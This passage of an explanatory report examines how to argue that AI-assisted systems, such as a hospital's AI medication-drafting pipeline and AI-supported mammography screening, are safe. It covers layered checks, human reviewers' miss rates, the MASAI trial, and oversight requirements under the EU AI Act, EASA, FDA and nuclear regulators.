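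By this standard, the safety claim can't count the pharmacist as a safeguard against errors that begin in the patient's record, such as a child's weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms, unless the pharmacist has another source for the information. The pharmacist may also have only a minute or two for each order.

A more basic difference is that the chemical plant's figure applies to a person responding to an alarm. The harmful orders in question reach the pharmacist without an alarm, because the second model has already passed them, so the pharmacist has to look for rare errors among thousands of normal orders. The figure of 0.1 does not apply to that task. It might suit orders that the second model flags, though the hospital would have to test even that.

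In the example, full credit for the pharmacist would reduce the rate of harm to 3 in a million. With no credit, it would be 3 in 100,000, less than twice the 1.7 in 100,000 that the hospital gets with a conditional miss rate of 55%. If the hospital has no good evidence about its pharmacists, leaving them out therefore weakens the claim only a little. They would still check the orders, and any errors they caught would reduce harm further than the claim assumes.

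### Person and machine as a diverse pair

The hospital can predict more if it knows which errors each layer tends to miss. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) worked out how to make such predictions for a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms.

Strigini and colleagues first considered a reader who studies the films alone and then looks at the program's marks. A cancer goes undetected only if both the reader and the program miss it. If the same cancers are hard for both, they will both miss a cancer more often than if their misses were independent, as with Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs. The reader must also follow the procedure, and Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers always would. A reader who looks at the marks first may let them influence the search.

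They therefore moved to a more general model, which allows the marks to affect the reader in any way. For a given class of cancers, let *m* be the chance that the program fails to mark the cancer, and let *h* be the reader's miss rate when the program does mark it. Let *t* be the amount by which the reader's miss rate rises when the program fails. The reader then misses a share

*h* + *m* × *t*

of the cancers in that class. The table uses their illustrative figures, which they consider realistic in size but did not take from a real program.

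| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Program fails to mark the cancer (*m*) | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when marked (*h*) | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when unmarked (*h* + *t*) | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Averaged over both classes, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. This average has three parts:

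E[*h*] + E[*m*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*m*, *t*) = 16.6% + 0.9% + 1.4%

The last two parts are the misses associated with the program's failures. An analyst who multiplied the average failure rate by the average effect of a failure on readers would find only 0.9 points. The covariance adds another 1.4 points, because the program fails most often on the cancers for which readers most need it.

Developers who look only at averages can therefore improve the program on the wrong cases. Cutting its failures on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are much rarer, lowers it to 17.1%. Even a perfect program would leave it at 16.6% unless the readers also improved. For the hospital, this means improving the second model on errors that pharmacists rarely catch without a flag, such as an allergy in a free-text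 note, because better detection of errors they already catch would add little.

The model also shows why a miss rate from a trial may not hold in practice. Suppose the trial includes twice as many difficult cancers as ordinary screening. Readers in the trial would miss 61% of the cancers that the program fails to mark, compared with 46% in ordinary screening, even though the readers and the program are the same. If the hospital measures its pharmacists separately on each kind of error, it can reweight the results to match the mix of errors it expects. But reweighting does not correct for changes in behaviour. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as the program improves, which would raise *t*.

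A high value of *t* may show that the program's failures mislead readers, but it may also arise because the class mixes cancers that are hard for everyone with cancers that are easy for everyone. The reader and the program would then tend to fail together even if the reader ignored the program's marks.

Ten years later, members of the same group found that the effect also depends on the reader. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the trial of 50 readers and 180 cases that had found no significant average effect of the prompts. They ranked the readers by how well each told cancers from healthy breasts without the program. The prompts raised the 44 lower-ranked readers' detection rate by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers, but lowered the six best readers' rate by 14.5 points (95%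 range 3.4 to 25.7) on 15 difficult ones.

The best readers may have had more room to get worse, since most of the others missed many of the difficult cancers anyway. But the finding rests on six people, and the researchers drew the dividing lines after looking at the data. Readers who are selected because they did well once also tend to do less well the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect, because a reader's rank was not clearly related to the share of cancers found. The result is reason enough for a hospital not to assume that its best pharmacists are safe from the AI's mistakes, but it is too uncertain to use in a calculation.

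### Measuring the whole arrangement at once

Owners can avoid estimating every conditional miss rate if they can compare the complete arrangement with the one it would replace. The Swedish MASAI trial made this comparison for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's main result.

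The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Most of these mammograms had a single reader. The AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

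The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

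The researchers decided in advance to call the AI arrangement non-inferior if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed. The result does not establish that the arrangement reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Lund University's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" is accurate about the count but overstates the test result.

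The evidence for higher sensitivity is better, although it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The published percentages imply about 75 more of them in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers, if missed, might have appeared more than two years later or never caused harm. Finding those would raise sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer.

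MASAI is strong evidence for the arrangement it tested. Its result includes every cancer that the AI and the radiologists both missed, so we don't need to assume how their failures are related. It does not show how often a radiologist catches a cancer that the AI scored as low risk, and it cannot justify removing the remaining radiologist. A clinic with different software, a different threshold for the second reading or less experienced readers would need a reason to expect the same result.

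The trial may seem to conflict with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks and appeared where the AI alone was better than the people alone. Where the people were better, the combination tended to beat both.

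The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no group in which the AI worked alone. The meta-analysis compared the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, which is a harder test. In most of its experiments, people received the AI's advice and made the final decision. In MASAI, the AI also determined which mammograms would get a second reader, so part of its value may have come from directing human attention to the riskier cases. The hospital could copy this by having two pharmacists check the orders that a model scores as riskiest. It would have to test the result, because an error in an order that the model scores as safe would get less human attention than any other.

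### Recording the claim and its doubts

Suppose the hospital improves its display so that pharmacists can see the source of each fact in the draft. It repeats the test on 100 errors that got past both programs, and this time the pharmacists miss 25. The rate of harm is now

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.0000075

or 0.75 in 100,000, just within the limit of one. The assurance case should give this calculation and the evidence for each figure. It should also state the main doubts about each figure, with what would follow if they were justified. Specialists call such a recorded doubt a defeater.

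| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Rate of harm if the doubt is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts a harmful order at most once in 1,000 orders | Silent trial that senior pharmacists judged | The judges missed half the harmful drafts | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| The dose-limit program passes at most 10% of these | Test on the AI's own errors | The new AI makes fewer gross errors, so the program passes 20% | 1.5 in 100,000 |
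| The second model misses at most 30% of the rest | Test on errors that the program passed | After an update, the model stops nothing | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| The pharmacist misses at most 25% of what remains | Test with planted errors | The planted errors were too easy, and the pharmacist catches no real ones | 3 in 100,000 |
| No shared fault defeats all three layers | Check of each weight against earlier records | One order in 100,000 is harmful because of a wrong weight that this check misses | 1.75 in 100,000 |

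Any one of these doubts, if correct, would mean that the system does not meet the limit, although the calculation seemed to show that it did. The hospital could look for more evidence, change the system or make a weaker claim. A claim of 3 in 100,000 would still hold if any one of the doubts were correct, but in making it the hospital would have to admit that it has not met its own limit.

Some doubts require a change to the system rather than more evidence. For example, if the hospital's contract keeps the second model at a fixed version, an unannounced update can no longer make the test out of date. Other doubts need someone responsible for checking them on a set date, for example by comparing planted errors each year with the errors that the hospital later discovers.

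The safety case should also account for statistical uncertainty. With 25 misses in 100, the true miss rate could be as high as 35%, which would put the rate of harm slightly above the limit even if every other figure were exact. In addition, 95% confidence in each of the four figures guarantees only 80% confidence that all four hold, because the 5% doubts can add up to 20%.

Any assumption that the layers fail independently should be stated separately, because it is easy to make without noticing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose camera software reports a bicycle on a motorway, perhaps because someone has painted one on the back of a lorry. A second system, which reasons from written rules, overrides the report because bicycles are not allowed there. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that two such different systems would fail independently, but add that this lacks experimental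 and theoretical confirmation. An assurance case would present the plausible argument as the claim and record the missing confirmation as a doubt about it.

### Arguing that the AI is no worse than two people

A MASAI-style assurance case instead claims that the new arrangement does no more harm than the old one. Lee and colleagues describe this as reasoning about marginal risk, with "no worse than baseline" as the standard. They note that the human or automated systems used as baselines often never went through formal certification.

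Comparison with current practice is attractive where an absolute limit would be arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly how many interval cancers are acceptable in a screening programme, but women already accept screening by two radiologists. There is a good case for replacing it with an arrangement that does as well and takes far less of the radiologists' time. The comparison also avoids holding the AI to a standard that people have never met.

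Showing that an AI arrangement is as safe as the current one does not establish that either is safe enough. The comparison limits failures only if somebody has measured the current failure rate and judged it acceptable. If a hospital's limit is one harmful order in 100,000 but doctors and pharmacists together now let through five, an AI arrangement could match them and still do five times as much harm as the limit allows.

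The comparison is also hard to carry out when harms are rare. MASAI had about 90 interval cancers in each group and passed partly because the AI group happened to have fewer. If the numbers had been equal, the 95% range would have extended to about 34% more cancers in the AI group, and the arrangement would have failed. With a 20% margin, a new arrangement that is exactly as safe as the old one needs about 230 harmful events in each group to have an even chance of passing. At one harmful order in 100,000, that means 46 million orders across both groups, or 230 years at the example hospital. A hundred such hospitals together could process that many in a little over two years.

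The kinds of harm may differ even when the totals match. Two tired pharmacists in different hospitals rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but a faulty update can reach every hospital that uses the model. The assurance case therefore needs separate limits for the harms the AI might introduce, as well as the comparison of totals.

The margin can also accumulate. Suppose each new version of the AI is compared only with the version before it, and each narrowly passes despite having a 20% higher rate of harm. After four replacements, that rate has doubled (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), although every version passed as "no worse". The hospital can prevent this by comparing every version with the original human arrangement. But it has to keep measuring that arrangement, and the people in it may have lost some of their skill after years of working with the AI.

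## What do laws and standards accept as justification?

The hospital can choose its own limit of one harmful order in 100,000, but a regulator or outside assessor usually decides whether its argument is good enough. Their rules differ in the evidence they require about the AI, the credit they give to guards and diverse layers, and whether they call for proof that the human reviewer catches errors. Most require only that the reviewer be a suitable person with the right tools and authority.

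### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and AI for listed purposes such as biometric identification. Software that drafts medication orders would probably be regulated as a medical device.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The article on human oversight also applies from these new dates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

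The amendment also clarifies that, under a grace period, a supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys its drafting software in 2029 could therefore get a product that never had to meet the oversight rules. This depends largely on whether an update to the underlying AI model counts as a significant change.

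The Act requires a supplier to manage risk, control its training data, produce technical documentation, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. Some products also need approval from a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has authorised. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that this assessor can examine the data and the model, obtain further evidence, and call for retraining if the results are poor.

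Article 15 of the Act accepts backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, so the hospital could include its guard, the dose-limit program, in the argument. The Act has no rule for how much risk reduction the hospital can claim for it.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs correctly, stay aware of their own automation bias, and reject an output or stop the system when necessary. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

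Neither article sets a maximum miss rate or requires anyone to measure the miss rate. The supplier must set thresholds for its software but not for the pharmacist who checks it. Gan and Gan add that the Act does not specify how overseers keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that competence for periods when an automated component is down.

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since neither training nor instructions have prevented that bias in experiments. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but the European Union has softened this slightly and now asks them only to take measures that support it. The competence rule in Article 26 remains in the Act.

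A strict authority might have a stronger argument if it relied on the word "effectively". The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. A pharmacist who lets through more than half of the harmful orders hardly prevents or minimises those risks, so the authority could ask for the measured miss rate. But a supplier could answer that the article governs the system's design, and that its design gives the pharmacist everything needed.

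### Two people for a face match

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Article 14* allows an exception in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest, if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

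The two people need not be very independent of each other. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system.

Suppose each of the two people, working alone, would accept 40% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would accept 16%. With high dependence, as the nuclear industry's THERP method defines it, the second person accepts 70% of the false matches the first accepted, so 28% get through. If they always agree, 40% get through. All three arrangements could comply with the rule.

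Having two people oversee a system can also diffuse responsibility between them. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they examined a hiring system with two official overseers.

### A standard that is still a draft

Suppliers usually show compliance by following a harmonised standard. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard for human oversight will be EN 18229-3. The British draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 30 July. The German draft followed on 7 August, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, set a comment deadline of 7 October. Suppliers can study the drafts, but following them does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

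International guidance on human oversight was open for comment until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025). AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a *Human oversight guideline* that explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

The final wording of EN 18229-3 could matter more to the hospital than Article 14 itself. If the standard requires suppliers to measure how often representative users catch errors, the law will in effect require proof that reviewers catch them. If it requires only a description of roles, training and stop buttons, a supplier will be able to comply without knowing whether reviewers catch any errors.

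### Machinery and aircraft

The amendment took machinery out of the main high-risk regime to avoid overlapping rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

That regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must then approve safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Notified bodies may have to assess these components for about 18 months before the new AI requirements apply. Locherer and colleagues found no systematic assessment method that notified bodies accept, and they cite a warning that there may be too few qualified bodies. They also point out that neither law defines "self-evolving". A manufacturer therefore can't be sure whether the term covers a network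 that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

Aviation also remains under its own regulators. When the Commission writes detailed rules about AI safety components in aviation, it must take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, grades AI by how much authority people keep. In its 2024 concept paper, a Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person as a team, and a Level 3 system decides and acts on its own. At the highest grade of Level 3, nobody can override the system. The hospital's drafting function would be Level 1 because a pharmacist must approve each order.

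In November 2025, EASA released for comment its first detailed proposal for AI rules, which covers Levels 1 and 2. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been writing a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025.

For the AI itself, EASA uses an approach called learning assurance, in which developers document and justify their data, training and verification, much as in AMLAS. Established aviation practice also lets engineers develop a component to a less demanding level if an independent guard protects the aircraft from its failures. This gives diversity some credit without multiplying the two components' failure rates.

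EASA also sets human factors objectives, but its levels describe what a person is allowed to do. A pilot may have full authority to overrule a wrong suggestion but not notice that it is wrong. Two Level 1 systems could therefore let very different numbers of errors reach the aircraft, depending on how easy the errors are to spot.

### Cars and industrial equipment

Standards for cars and factories rely more on the safety case. Locherer and colleagues say that one is required by UL 4600 (an American standard for autonomous products), ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) and ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety in general). However, TR 5469 cannot require a safety case, because ISO technical reports are only informative. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, that will contain requirements.

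A safety case suits learned components because it doesn't need a fixed list of development steps. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 don't set a universal failure rate for AI, so the quality of the argument depends heavily on who checks it.

Locherer and colleagues also describe safety performance indicators, which test after release whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In their example, an indicator triggers an alarm when a system misses the same person in five successive frames. Engineers then look for the cause and update the system. The hospital could monitor its claim that pharmacists miss at most 25% of the harmful orders that reach them in the same way. If pharmacists missed 40 of the next 100 planted errors, the hospital would have to withdraw the claim until it found out why.

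These standards give credit for guards and diversity. ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, allows manufacturers to split a requirement at the strictest safety level between two sufficiently independent components, each developed to a lower level. TR 5469 describes conventional supervision functions that keep an AI within safe limits, and discusses redundancy and diversity. Independence is difficult to show when both components were trained on similar data.

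UL 4600 was written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a manufacturer cannot rely on an attentive driver to make up for a gap in the safety argument. Cars with partial automation still depend on the driver. Locherer and colleagues note that developers of assisted systems assume a human operator is responsible for safety and will handle whatever the engineering missed. The two fatal Ford crashes in early 2024 show what can happen when that assumption is wrong.

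### American medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking for proof of how people perform when using AI. Makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images commonly submit reader studies, in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also covers how people use a device, along with data, model performance and monitoring after release.

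Reader studies measure the human and the machine together, but average accuracy can be good even when the miss rate is high. For the hospital's purposes, the maker would also have to include enough cases in which the AI was wrong and report the results for them.

Some decision support software is exempt from these requirements because a human can review its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

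A supplier of drafting software might try to qualify by showing the pharmacist the patient's test results and the prescribing rules behind each order. That would be good design because it makes errors easier to find. But the law requires that pharmacists be able to review the basis for an order, without requiring that they actually do so when handling 200,000 orders a year. If the software qualifies, the FDA does not examine its error rate before it reaches the ward.

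### Nuclear plants

In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published considerations for developing AI systems in nuclear applications. These are principles rather than requirements, and they build on existing safety engineering. Under these principles, the care an application needs depends on the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy. They also cover human and organisational factors but set no miss rate for a person who checks an AI's output.

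A nuclear operator can benefit from an AI without relying on it for safety, because the plant has separate protection systems. US rules already require control room staff to practice and be tested, although regulators wrote those rules long before anyone proposed using AI there.

| Regime | Evidence about the AI | Credit for guards and diversity | Proof that the person performs |
|---|---|---|---|
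| EU AI Act | Documentation, data controls and tests against preset thresholds | Accepts backups and fail-safe plans, with no figure | Competence and suitable design, no measured miss rate |
| EASA | Learning assurance | Less demanding development for a protected component | Human factors objectives, no general miss rate |
| Car and industrial standards | Safety case with measurable claims | Yes, if the components are sufficiently independent | Only if the safety case relies on a person and the assessor insists |
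| FDA, medical devices | Performance data | Depends on the device | Often a reader study, usually of overall accuracy |
| FDA, exempt decision support | None before sale | Not assessed | The professional must be able to review the basis |
| Nuclear | Existing safety principles, adapted to AI | Yes, through separate protection systems | Licence and annual test for reactor operators, nothing specific to AI review |

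### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies still make the algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

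This criticism applies well to the American exemption for decision support, since the possibility of human review replaces an examination of the software. The EU's amended definition of a safety component could have a similar effect. Under this definition, AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and AI meant solely for "user assistance" does not count. A supplier might therefore describe its product as an assistant and leave safety to the user. This would not help the supplier if the AI is itself a regulated medical device, but it could matter for AI inside other products.

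Green's objection has less force against the rest of the AI Act. For a high-risk system, human oversight is required in addition to data controls, documentation and testing, so a supplier cannot skip those by adding a reviewer. But a supplier may still accept a higher error rate in the software because it expects the reviewer to catch the extra errors, and nobody has to check whether the reviewer does.

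Green was also writing about government decisions, such as those on benefits or bail, where it can be hard to establish which decision was right. Doctors can often find out later whether a patient had cancer, which let the MASAI trial compare two complete screening arrangements, including the radiologists' mistakes. The trial shows that an owner can sometimes produce the evidence Green asks for, though it required more than 100,000 women.

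### A framework and some tests

Gaube and colleagues take Green's warning about an illusion of control as a problem to solve. Their framework, from March 2026, grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's presence alone counts for nothing. They also list conditions that oversight needs in order to work. For the pharmacist, these would be as follows:

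- The record contains the relevant allergy or kidney test, and the pharmacist can open it in time.
- The screen and the schedule allow the pharmacist to notice it.
- The pharmacist understands what it means for this order.
- The pharmacist has the skill, the authority and the willingness to stop the order.
- Stopping it is practical, because someone can write a replacement before the patient needs the drug.

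The framework separates oversight of single outputs, which is the pharmacist's job, from oversight of the system over time. Someone else checks weeks of results for drift or unfair treatment of a group and can have the model retrained, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. This arrangement would catch the hospital's slightly low doses for a small patient group.

Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them assign responsibilities and find dependencies they might have overlooked, but they did not measure whether it helped overseers catch more errors. A hospital could complete every field of the template while its pharmacists missed 55% of the harmful orders, so it also needs to test its oversight. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is hard to test, because the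 legal criteria are difficult to turn into measurements and standard methods may not capture how people, technology and organisations interact.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose measurements that would at least reveal the worst cases. They call human oversight "fictional" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. To detect this, they would track how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override or escalate, and what share of planted errors they catch. They would also set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions. The paper is an argument without new data, but the share of planted errors caught is the number the hospital needs for its safety case.

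The other measurements are harder to interpret. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a reviewer who approves nearly everything may have a very good AI or may not be reading. Long review times also prove little if the relevant note is missing from the screen. The hospital can tell these cases apart by planting errors, because it knows which orders are wrong.

Gan and Gan would run such tests with the automated checker on and off, and repeat them over the years. A low score without the checker shows that the people cannot take over if it fails. The tests can also reveal whether people follow the checker even when it is wrong, or whether it has stopped working without anyone noticing.

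Regulators who require these tests would need to decide who is responsible for the results. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can make individual overseers scapegoats for failures that began elsewhere. If pharmacists miss 40% of planted errors because they have only 40 seconds per order, disciplining the slowest or least accurate ones will not help. A rule should therefore hold the hospital responsible for the miss rate of the whole review process, including the pharmacists' schedule and the screen they use.

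### What reactor operators have to prove

The AI Act requires "necessary competence" but sets no minimum amount of practice, no rule for people who have been away, and no test. American rules for reactor operators include all three. An operator who works fewer than the minimum number of shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision before working alone again. As Gan and Gan describe, every licensed operator must also pass an operating test each year and regularly practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where needed.

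The practice rule alone would not be enough for a pharmacist. Its minimum of seven eight-hour shifts is 56 hours a quarter, enough time to review about 860 orders at 3.9 minutes each. In the hospital's original calculation, one order in 2,000 was harmful by the time it reached the pharmacist, so a pharmacist could meet the minimum every quarter and see fewer than two harmful orders a year. Practice helps people keep their general skill, but they also need planted errors so that they can practise finding rare errors and learn which ones they missed.

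An annual test fills part of that gap, because the examiner chooses the faults. But it does not measure the miss rate in daily work, because operators know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong. The hospital needs to know what its pharmacists catch late in an ordinary shift. A test with a few scenarios can show that someone is not competent, but it cannot support a claim that an individual's miss rate is 2%, which would require them to catch about 150 errors without a miss.

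The hospital could combine the two approaches. If it needs eight full-time pharmacists, it could plant 19 errors a year in each one's normal work, or 152 in total. If the pharmacists caught every error, the hospital could claim that the team misses at most 2% of errors, but it could not claim this for each pharmacist. An annual test without the AI would show whether each pharmacist can still do the job when the software is down.

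The nuclear industry does not rely on even licensed operators to respond quickly to a fault. Designers of British reactors have traditionally aimed for automatic systems to keep the plant safe for the first 30 minutes, so that nobody has to diagnose the problem and act at once. The hospital expects more of its pharmacist, who has a few minutes at most and no automatic system as backup.
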